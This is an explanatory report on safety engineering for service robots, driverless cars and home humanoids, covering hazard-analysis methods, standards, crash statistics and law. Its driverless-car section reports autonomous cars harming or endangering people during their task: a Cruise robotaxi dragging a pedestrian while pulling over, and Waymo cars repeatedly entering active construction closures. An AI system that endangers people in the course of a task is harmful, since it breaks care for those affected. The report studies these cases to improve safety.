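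The approach has an advantage for robots whose jobs change, because a rule about wet floors applies to every task, including tasks that nobody had thought of when they wrote the rule. Other rules, such as the one for taking an object from a person, apply only to a particular task, and a new task may need new ones.

When something unexpected happens, the safety layer stops the robot until somebody or something resolves the problem. Its designers call this the safest result of any error or failure. Factory fences rely on the same assumption that stopping is safest, which holds for a robot that sorts parts.

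### When contact is the job

If a robot stops halfway through pulling a jacket up someone's arms, the person may be stuck in an awkward position, and a frail person who tries to get free may fall. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, point out that regulations often recommend emergency stops to avoid collisions, but that a stop could injure a person whom a robot is dressing or helping to balance.

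One study examined a two-armed Baxter robot that helps people put on garments such as jackets and surgical gowns. The robot asks whether the person is ready, finds and grasps the garment, holds it in position, moves it onto the body and asks for confirmation at the end. The task is difficult because the robot has to locate the person to within 5 millimetres and follow an arm or a leg through movements of up to 20 centimetres.

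The safety standards the team reviewed mostly treat contact as something to avoid or limit, but this robot has to stay in contact throughout the job. Contact can also give a robot useful information. The team cites a robotic walking guide that estimates where its user is heading partly from the forces on its handles. A dressing robot could similarly detect a sleeve caught on an elbow.

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used SHARD with UML diagrams to look for faults in the robot's operation, and STPA to look for dangerous actions by the person. To reduce bias, one researcher carried out the analysis and another assessed the shortcomings of the methods. They concluded that no existing technique covers all the risks of robots that physically assist people.

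Industrial hazard analysis methods deal with human error only indirectly. In a factory, a trained operator supervises the robot and can make up for some of its mistakes. The user of a dressing robot may have limited mobility or be sensitive to touch, and may be alone with the robot. People with different conditions also need different limits on force and posture, because what is safe for one person could hurt another.

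A study of one robot can't show that every existing method is inadequate. But the example about stopping doesn't depend on how many robots the team studied, and it undermines the safeguard that most fenced and collaborative applications rely on. The team's analysis also has a gap, because its flow chart of the dressing sequence assumes that the person follows the planned steps. The team acknowledges that this is a simplification. Someone getting dressed may well reach for the wrong sleeve or turn to answer a question.

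### Ethical hazards

Some harms from a care robot involve no contact. A robot that watches someone's face for signs of loneliness could invade their privacy or make them doubt their own feelings. These harms fall outside ISO 12100's definition of harm. The British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, lists many such hazards but gives no procedure for finding them in a particular robot.

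*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) keeps HAZOP guide words such as "more", "late" and "never", but participants look for differences between what the robot does and what its user expects, instead of departures from the design intent. This partly avoids HAZOP's trouble with harmful design intentions, because a robot that works exactly as designed can still do something its user didn't expect.

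They tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and gave it three functions: reminding the user to take medicine, offering to set up a video call if the user seemed lonely, and suggesting stretching exercises after a long period without movement. Prompted by the word "more", participants imagined the robot offering calls more often than the user wanted. They thought the user might lose concentration, come to prefer the robot's company to other people's, or start to see their own facial expressions as a problem. Prompted by the word "opposite", they noticed that the robot treats company as always desirable, although some cultures value periods of seclusion.

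The workshop recorded 21 hazards, counting the same hazard again when it arose in a different way. Two were not in BS 8611. One was loss of confidence in one's own feelings, and the other was that the user might come to see socialising as a remedy for something bad instead of a pleasure. The group ran out of time before fully discussing the reminder function.

The five participants were the five authors, who all felt positive about the method. They also thought people could have found the simplest hazards, such as loss of privacy, without it.

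In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) used the method at a school in Hatfield, England, where 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 analysed the same three functions on a smaller robot, Pepper. The pupils noticed more quickly than the researchers that the robot might not respect cultural differences. From the two workshops together, the team identified a third hazard missing from BS 8611 and named it cultural flattening. It occurs when a user starts to believe that the robot's prompts reflect how they ought to live, and loses touch with their own culture.

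Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% (at most nine of the 13 pupils) thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the guide words. One of the hazards they named was the loss of privacy, which the researchers had thought easy to find. An untrained group may therefore gain more from the guide words than experts do, but a fair test would need a second group of pupils working without the guide words.

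The same project included a companion method that uses guide words to improve written descriptions of a robot, so that people without technical knowledge can take part. Writers tried it on their own fiction at two workshops in Belfast and mostly found it helpful. Menon and colleagues have not yet had a group use both methods, first improving a description of a robot and then using it to look for hazards. They call the results so far a proof of concept.

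### The designer still writes the list of tasks

These robots would work in surroundings that their designers could not fully describe, but in every study the designers decided what the robot would do. Guiochet's analysts began with 9 to 15 use cases per robot. Menon and colleagues gave participants three functions. When Woodman and colleagues wanted their part-sorting robot to also accept parts from a person, they added a branch to the task diagram and included it in the hazard analysis.

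The environmental survey comes closest to working without a task list, because it is meant to find hazards unrelated to the mission. But Dogramadzi and colleagues found in their trials that analysts still need to know roughly what the robot is for, or they can't tell which situations it will get into.

Whether an interaction counts as mission or non-mission also depends on the task. A towel on the floor is an obstacle for a robot that guides someone to the dining room. For a robot told to "tidy the bathroom", the same towel is something to pick up, and the hazards change from tripping and tangled wheels to the robot putting it somewhere unsafe. An analyst can sort the objects once for a guide robot in a care home, but the sorting changes with each request for a home robot that takes any request.

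Dogramadzi and colleagues expected their method to work for fairly simple robots that do a few tasks in predictable places. They wrote that as tasks and places multiply, the number of possible interactions grows so fast that finding them by hand becomes impractical. They thought a dependable robot would eventually have to recognise unfamiliar features of its surroundings and work out for itself how to stay safe around them. Woodman and colleagues also expected manual analysis at the design stage to become infeasible for robots that adapt, and noted in 2012 that no automated analysis existed to replace it.

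## Driverless cars: one task in an open environment (2016 to 2026)

A driverless car has one task, to take people from one place to another without hitting anything, but no engineer can list everything that might turn up on a public road. Car makers therefore ran into only half of the problem that the Bristol team had predicted for service robots, because their cars had to cope with varied surroundings while doing a single task.

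In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, drove under a trailer crossing a highway in Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla said that neither the driver nor the system had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. US crash investigators concluded that the system could not recognise a truck crossing its path, and that Tesla had not designed it to. No part had failed, so an analysis of part failures would not have found the hazard.

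### Declaring where the car may drive

Engineers narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which they have designed the system to work. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) allows these conditions to cover places, times, weather and the state of the car, such as its speed. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at moderate speeds and without snow. On the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation that ISO uses, only level 5 has an unlimited domain. Robotaxis are at level 4, so they need no human driver within their domain.

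A boundary on a map can define part of the domain. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has a map of the area in Northern California where Waymo, a robotaxi company, may run cars without drivers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger area in November 2025.

In effect, the domain fills in the "space" row of the ISO 12100 form with a description instead of a measured floor. But the description protects people only while actual conditions match it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that somebody also has to keep the car from operating outside its domain, and that without a driver, the automated system has to do this. If the domain excludes snow and snow starts during a trip, the car has to notice and respond.

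The car should then reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, typically by parking at the kerb. This is the counterpart of the stopped press arm, but it is harder to achieve because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash. Pulling over can also hurt someone. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise has lost its California permits for driverless testing and deployment, according to the California State Assembly.

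### Harm without a fault

Car makers already had ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It assumes that the intended function is safe, much as a HAZOP takes the design intent as its baseline. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that this assumption leaves out, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

Such hazards come from what ISO calls functional insufficiencies. The specification may be incomplete, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign, or the technology may have a limit, such as a camera whose range is too short.

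An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until something in the scene, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's poor object recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), when a car misses an object, the triggering condition includes the object and anything that made it harder to see, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. In the Florida crash, the triggering condition would be a white trailer side-on against a bright sky.

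Misuse can also trigger a system's mistake. If a driver switches on a highway system in a city, it may ignore a stop sign. ISO treats a driver who falls asleep differently, because sleeping removes the person who could have corrected the mistake but doesn't cause it. The standard doesn't cover deliberate abuse.

The standard's 2019 forerunner mainly covered driver assistance. The 2022 edition covers every level of automation and adds a clause on monitoring cars after release. ISO's 2021 draft also had an annex on using STPA to look for these hazards. STPA suits them because it was built to analyze accidents in which every part works.

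### Four areas and how testing changes them

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples here are illustrative, and those in the bottom row can be identified only with hindsight.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a clear lane in daylight | Area 2: a white trailer against a bright sky, after tests have shown that the cameras miss it |
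| **Unknown** | Area 4: a street parade that the car would handle well | Area 3: an arrangement of traffic cones that the car would read as an open lane |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. Developers start from the operational design domain, look for conditions that could trigger a weakness, and turn these into concrete tests on a track, in simulation or on the road. They also drive long distances to meet conditions they didn't think of. If a test car drives between the cones, the developers learn about the scenario, and it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If they improve the software and the car then handles the cones properly, the scenario moves to Area 1. They could also restrict the domain so that the car never meets such cones.

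*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the number of scenarios in an area does not measure risk. One hazardous scenario that happens every day may matter more than a thousand that happen once a decade. Developers can evaluate known scenarios one at a time, but they can only estimate the risk from unknown ones statistically, by counting how often a car gets into hazardous situations over many miles.

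ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). ISO's example of an acceptance criterion is "one accident per X km", with X derived from traffic statistics, and the developer has to supply and justify the number.

### The safety case

UL 4600, which the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires the developer to put that defence in writing as a safety case, which consists of claims about the vehicle, arguments for the claims and evidence for the arguments. The standard has long lists of topics that the developer must either cover or justify leaving out. It also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for the tests.

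For example, a developer might claim that its car does not enter closed lanes. The argument could be that the car recognises cones, barriers and signs, and the evidence could be test results from several hundred layouts. An assessor can ask whether road crews always use those layouts, and what happens when the wind has blown half the cones over. UL 4600 also calls for the developer to keep measuring, after release, whether the claims hold. If even one car enters a closed lane, something in the argument is wrong, even if nobody is hurt.

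A safety case shows the reasoning behind a safety claim, which a list of hazards paired with safeguards doesn't always do. It does not find hazards by itself, and the developer who writes it wants to release the car, so its value depends on how rigorously the assessor challenges it.

### How much harmless driving is enough

Evidence from use can put an upper limit on the chance of harm. Suppose each trip has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of *n* harmless trips in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* harmless trips we have 95% confidence that the chance of harm per trip is below about 3/*n*.

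| Harmless trips in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per trip |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If one of the trips does cause harm, the last row needs about 4.7 million trips instead of 3 million.

The same rule applies to miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers in the US, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

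California requires much less before a company can apply to deploy. Developers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Even if nobody is injured in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the injury crash rate is 60 per million miles, about sixteen times Waymo's estimate for human drivers on comparable streets. Testing over this distance can expose a bad system, but most of the case for a good one has to rest on other evidence.

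The rule also requires that the trips be independent and come from the same conditions as later use, so a million miles driven in sunshine are weak evidence about driving in fog.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes, or 82%, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but Waymo says it is still too small to judge deaths separately.

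An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results by city, which ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives, agree with Waymo's in two places and not in the third:

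| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction, Waymo | Reduction, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |

Waymo's own crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco. Its 90% figure comes from the very high human benchmark, which Waymo weights towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The two studies probably also counted different kinds of crash, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong, only that the results depend heavily on the comparison used.

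Waymo also raises the human figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still a big improvement on human drivers. I see no plausible correction that would reverse it.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a more basic objection from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that pooling versions is common in vehicle safety research, and that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group to draw firm conclusions. It uses its safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new version is ready.

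### A closed lane on Highway 101

The crash figures cover only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into construction zones. The company paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban stays until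 Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo has also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and says the November construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

Any list of freeway hazards would include construction, so the list was probably not the problem. Closures can be laid out in many ways, and a layout that a car cannot handle stays in Area 3 until a car encounters it. The May incidents moved some of these layouts into Area 2, but the corrections did not cover enough of the others.

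The three cars on Highway 101 ran similar software and met the same closure, so their failures were closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones. If the software had interpreted the closure correctly, three successes there would also have added little more evidence than one.

Nobody was hurt, so an injury count would have missed this behavior. The DMV acted on what the cars did, which lets a regulator step in before the first death. But the gap was discovered on public roads, with road workers on the other side of the cones.

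### From roads to homes

Several parts of this approach would work for a home robot. Its maker can declare an operational design domain, such as level floors and good lighting, and give the robot sensors to check that it is still within that domain. For each skill, engineers can look for triggering conditions, such as a glass jug that the cameras can't see. They can also monitor robots in service and withdraw one skill from every home at once, as Waymo withdrew freeway trips while its cars kept driving on city streets.

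Other parts depend on features of driving that homes lack. Thousands of cars use the same junctions, so correcting a map helps all of them, while correcting a map of one kitchen helps one household. Traffic law sets what a car must do at a red light, so other road users know what to expect. California's police can now cite driverless cars for breaking it (ABC7 San Francisco, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). No similar code covers a child reaching for the pan a robot is carrying. Crashes are also easy to count, whereas a fire that starts an hour after a robot leaves the kitchen may never be traced to the robot.

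A thousand robots doing 20 tasks a day would need 150 days to complete three million harmless tasks. Waymo, with more than half a million rides a week, completes three million in about six weeks. But the 3/*n* rule assumes "the same conditions", and a robot's tasks vary more than Waymo's rides do. Almost every Waymo ride is evidence about the next one, because every ride is the same task.

Suppose one household request in 10,000 involves mixing cleaning products. Three million tasks would include only about 300 such requests. If all 300 were harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harm for that kind of request would be 1 in 100, even though the bound for all requests was 1 in a million. The overall bound would also stop being valid as soon as owners began asking for new kinds of tasks.

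## Safety standards and law for robots in homes (2014 to 2026)

Robotaxi companies in California need permits, which the state can narrow or withdraw. A company that sells home robots usually needs no such permit. It does its own safety assessment with help from technical standards, and general laws on product safety and liability apply if the robot hurts someone.

Most standards are voluntary, but if the European Union has officially recognised one for a particular law, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the maker has to show how the product meets each requirement.

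### ISO 13482

The main standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, from 2014. ISO wrote it for personal care robots, which it defines as service robots that directly improve people's quality of life, leaving out medical uses. It covers three types in particular:

- Mobile servant robots travel around and do jobs such as handling objects or giving information.
- Physical assistant robots add to a person's own abilities. Examples are powered walking aids and wearable suits.
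- Person carrier robots transport people.

A humanoid that clears the dishes would be a mobile servant robot. The standard groups hazards under fifteen headings. The table shows six of them, with illustrative examples for a robot that carries cups between a kitchen and a living room.

| Heading in ISO 13482 | Example |
|---|---|
| Charging the battery | The battery overheats at night |
| Robot shape | A child scrapes an arm on a sharp edge |
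| Robot motion | The robot tips over on a thick rug |
| People's lack of awareness of the robot | Someone steps backwards into it |
| Localization and navigation errors | The robot misjudges where the stairs begin |
| Incorrect autonomous decisions and actions | The robot serves a cup of cleaning fluid as water |

A manufacturer can deal with most of these hazards if it knows the robot and has a rough idea of the home. To prevent the mistake with the cleaning fluid, it must also know what the robot will handle and for whom.

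ISO 13482 gives about one page to incorrect decisions and actions, and eight to robot motion. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" without human intervention, so a decision is easiest to call incorrect, and to test, when the task is settled in advance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the companion report ISO/TR 23482-1 includes methods for testing the reliability of autonomous decisions. These methods are guidelines, and makers choose those that suit the robot's design and use. For example, a maker could put a thousand cups in front of the robot and count how often it picks the wrong one. That test would be of little help if the owner later asked the robot to sort medicines.

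### What ISO leaves to the maker

Besides the ISO 12100 risk assessment, ISO 13482 requires a new hazard search for each design. The annex of typical hazards in ISO 13482 is a starting point, and ISO warns makers not to treat it as complete.

Makers also have to devise their own methods for estimating the risks, case by case. Suppose a robot might brush against a child in a doorway. ISO defines "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits, so the maker first decides whether to permit this contact, then has to show that the risk is acceptable. ISO cautions that in 2014 there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts. The limits for industrial robots that followed in 2016 were based on data from healthy adults. The maker would therefore have to find or produce data on children, and show that the numbers and the measurements were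 valid.

A careful company can do this well. A careless one can choose convenient data, and ISO does not check the result.

### The revision

ISO put a draft of the second edition to a vote between August and November 2024. The draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable "service robots" for personal and professional use. ISO removed the clauses on person carriers, expanded those on wearable robots, and added requirements on cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that use lifts. A new 17-page binding annex covers how reliably the safety functions must perform.

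The draft's scope is also narrower in one respect. The 2014 edition covers pets and property where appropriate, but the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and mentions neither. The draft's part on autonomous decisions is still about a page long.

ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 in July 2025, according to the standards distributor iTeh. *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), Le Fil Robotique's summary of a buyers' guide, reports that the draft was still in the final approval stage in September 2026. Some companies already treat the new edition as settled. For example, the testing firm Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* offers a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026". The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the revision.

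### Other standards

The IEC, which published the HAZOP standard, is preparing a standard for household robots. BSI issued the British draft, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*, for public comment in January 2026. Its subtitle, "Particular requirements", is the phrase the IEC uses for standards on single kinds of appliance, such as vacuum cleaners. Writing a standard for one kind of appliance works best when the appliance has a well-understood purpose.

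ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that must balance actively, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO refers makers of other balancing robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Another project, ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to collect requirements common to service and industrial robots. UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.

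| Standard | Robots covered | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current, awaiting replacement |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft, unpublished in September 2026 |
| IEC 63682 | Household robots | Draft for comment, January 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots on industrial sites | Committee draft |
| ISO 25874 | Service and industrial robots in general | Working draft, 2026 |
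| UL 3300 | Service and entertainment robots, among others | Published |

ISO 25785-1 and ISO 25874 both exclude hazards from dangerous loads such as acids, as ISO 10218 does for factory arms. ISO 13482 has no such exclusion, so it covers a home robot that carries drain cleaner, but the manufacturer has to identify that hazard.

### When cutting the power is the hazard

A robot that walks on two legs needs power to stay upright. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for a study group at the engineering association IEEE, point out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without power. They report that the average humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and has a mass of 66 kilograms. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 70 centimetres in a fall, it releases about 450 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight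 falling 4.6 metres. Only part of that energy would reach someone underneath, but Prather and Keller warn that the robot could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person. They found that all current models have hard outer surfaces except those made by two companies, 1X and Clone.

The usual emergency stop cuts power, which would make a walking robot fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses power, as a press arm does when its brakes close, but a walking robot is safe only while its software keeps it balanced.

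Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied the problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot walked between two workstations and moved a one-inch cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the beam, a safety controller sent a wireless command, and software on the robot sent the walking controller a command to halt and stand. The robot was also designed to stand still if it lost the connection, and a person had to reset it before it could move again.

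A safety stop like this has three stages: detecting the person, deciding to stop, and stopping. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for each stage of an ordinary emergency stop. In a Siemens reference design, the first two stages together have about 5.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 19,000 years of continuous use. The third stage is a pair of switches that cut the power.

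On the humanoid, the third stage depends on balancing software and a computer that is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues had no failure rate for this stage, so they do not claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level. A stop command might also arrive while the robot has one foot in the air. They mention another team's neural network that predicts whether a robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it is too late, but the network gives only a probability, not a guarantee.

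The study covers one robot and a very light load. Showing how often the robot fails to stop properly would take a great deal of testing. But the basic problem comes from physics, and it is worse in a home, where there is no light curtain and a toddler may be sitting next to the robot. A flat battery could also make the robot fall without anyone pressing a button.

One solution is a safer design with a wheeled base that is stable without power. A robot with this base can't climb stairs, but some buyers would accept that.

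### European law

Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the maker to assess hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale, including those from the intended evolution of its "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". A maker that plans for its robot to keep learning in the owner's home must therefore consider the foreseeable hazards of what the robot might learn.

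The same annex has a stricter rule for self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times. An independent body has to take part in the approval if a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot can stop, uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour.

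The rule about the defined task seems to directly address open-ended requests, but its effect is uncertain. A maker could argue that a neural network that stops learning before sale is not self-evolving, and so falls outside the rule, even if the owner gives it a new job every hour. A maker might also define the task as "household work", which would satisfy the wording of the rule without narrowing the task. Market authorities could reject such a broad definition, but the text does not specify how narrow a task has to be.

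It is unclear whether the EU Machinery Regulation covers every home robot, because it exempts domestic household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is a household appliance, but a humanoid that vacuums and also lifts people out of chairs is harder to classify. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that relates the standard to the regulation, so the drafters evidently expected the regulation to apply to at least some service robots.

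Le Fil Robotique reports that none of the five ISO texts in the buyers' guide that are relevant to humanoids and legged robots had been published, although the regulation was only months away. It adds that compliance depends on what the robot does, so the same humanoid may need to meet different standards on a production line and as a service robot. Buyers should therefore define where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be near it, which a household buying a robot for general help usually can't do.

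The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products where more specific rules leave a gap. A product is safe under the regulation if it presents no more than minimal acceptable risks under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The assessment must consider vulnerable users such as children and, where relevant, the product's ability to learn.

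The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Injured people can claim compensation without proving the maker was negligent. Courts deciding whether a product is defective consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning. A maker can remain liable for defects caused by its own later software updates. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

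Foreseeability will be difficult to judge for robots that follow any instruction. If a maker sells a robot for wiping worktops and an owner tells it to bathe a baby, the maker can argue that nobody would expect this. The argument is much weaker if the maker advertised the robot as able to do anything around the house. Such broad advertising probably makes a wider range of requests foreseeable, so it could increase the maker's legal exposure without helping it find the hazards.

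### The United States and China

The United States has no general approval process for home robots. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission can seek a recall, and it relies on voluntary standards where they work well enough. Injured people can sue under state law. Many state courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, so makers have reason to think in advance about unusual requests from users.

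Recent US federal action on robots has mostly concerned where they come from. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added advanced foreign-made robots to its list of security risks, as Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) reports. New models can no longer get the authorisation they usually need for sale in the United States. The measure covers humanoids and four-legged robots that can gather detailed information about their surroundings. In October, Le Fil Robotique's *La Maison-Blanche rend sa décision au titre de la Section 232* (2026) described a presidential proclamation on a finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Neither measure assesses the risk of a robot falling on someone, and neither would affect an American-made robot that posed that risk.

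Some American robot makers want to keep safety rules voluntary. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, has urged policymakers to favour industry-led standards over binding regulation. Industry has much of the expertise, but Agility would also benefit from lighter rules.

China adopted ISO 13482 as a recommended national standard in 2018. Its Product Quality Law counts a product as defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or property, or if it fails to meet national or industry safety standards where such standards exist. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry released a framework for future standards on humanoid robots that includes a part on safety and ethics. Many of the detailed requirements for home robots are still to come, as in Europe.

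### What makers disclose

The EU requires machinery makers to keep their risk assessments on file and show them to authorities on request. Makers do not have to publish them, so buyers mostly have to rely on marketing, manuals and interviews.

1X has said more than most companies about which tasks its robot will not do. When it began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it said the robot would not handle hot, heavy or sharp things. NEO also has a soft body, and a remote operator can take over for chores it has not learned.

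Such limits let a designer analyse the robot without knowing every request. For example, a robot that never picks up knives can't cut anyone with one, whatever it is asked to do. But the limits don't exclude every dangerous object. A bottle of bleach is cold, light and blunt, and so is a towel, which can catch fire if the robot leaves it on a hot hob. The limits also work only if the robot can tell when an object exceeds them, and a ceramic mug looks the same whether the tea inside is cold or near boiling.

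Figure, another American company developing humanoids for homes, announced a centre for humanoid safety in early 2025 and promised regular updates on its work. In November 2025, its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges Figure dismissed him in September, days after he made his most direct safety complaints. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also claims the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

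The legal dispute is mainly about why Gruendel lost his job, so a judgment might not settle how dangerous the robots were. Published force tests and a risk assessment would be much better evidence, but companies have little legal reason to provide either.

### Is case-by-case assessment enough?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on how the robot and the person affect each other. For example, if a resident leans forward to take a cup and the robot backs away to keep its distance, the resident may lose their balance, even though the robot did what its collision rules required.

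Lee says the revision has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards of this kind. He also rejects limiting home robots to tidy rooms and healthy adults, because clutter, children and frail residents are normal in homes. He asks whose way of walking should count as normal, since older people are often the intended users but are not systematically represented in the working groups.

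In the introduction to the 2024 draft, ISO argues for relying on risk assessment because the hazards, and therefore the right protective measures, depend on the application, the installation and how closely people interact with the robot. This is reasonable, since a force limit low enough for every frail person could prevent a robot from helping anyone out of bed. ISO also publishes guidance, with examples, for makers who have little experience of risk assessment.

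Part of the criticism is too broad. ISO writes standards, but enforcing them is up to governments. Test methods for autonomous decisions exist, though only as guidelines. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support wellbeing, similarly finds that the 2014 edition does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. The 2024 draft has a section on mental stress, but that is narrower than the unhealthy attachment to a robot that worried the study's participants.

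Lee's point about mutual reactions is stronger, because a test of the robot alone could miss the resident who overbalances. He proposes asking instead whether the robot stays safe across the full range of conditions it will meet, but describing that range would be as hard as listing the contexts for an STPA. Including older people in the working groups would be easier and would probably reveal hazards that engineers overlook.

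ISO's argument also has a weakness, because a home has no integrator to assess each new application. The maker can assess the applications it has thought of, but not those the owner thinks of later.

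## What breaks when a home robot accepts any instruction (2022 to 2026)

Most household machines do only what their controls offer, so their makers know every request an owner can make. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can start, stop and return to its charger. An instruction-following robot accepts any sentence its owner can think of, which a language model turns into a plan.

### From sentence to movement

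The first systems of this kind used a language model to plan. SayCan, from 2022, had a fixed set of skills, such as finding an object or picking it up, and the model chose which skills to use and in what order. In Code as Policies, the model wrote short programs that called the robot's functions.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, treat a later system, RT-2, as the turning point. RT-2 represents robot movements as tokens, the units a language model uses to read and write text. Its developers trained it on web data and robot demonstrations together, so a single network turns camera images and a sentence into movements. Researchers call such a network a vision-language-action model. The 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA was then released freely, and π0 produced smooth movements fast enough for delicate handling. One training dataset holds about a million demonstrations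 from 22 kinds of robot.

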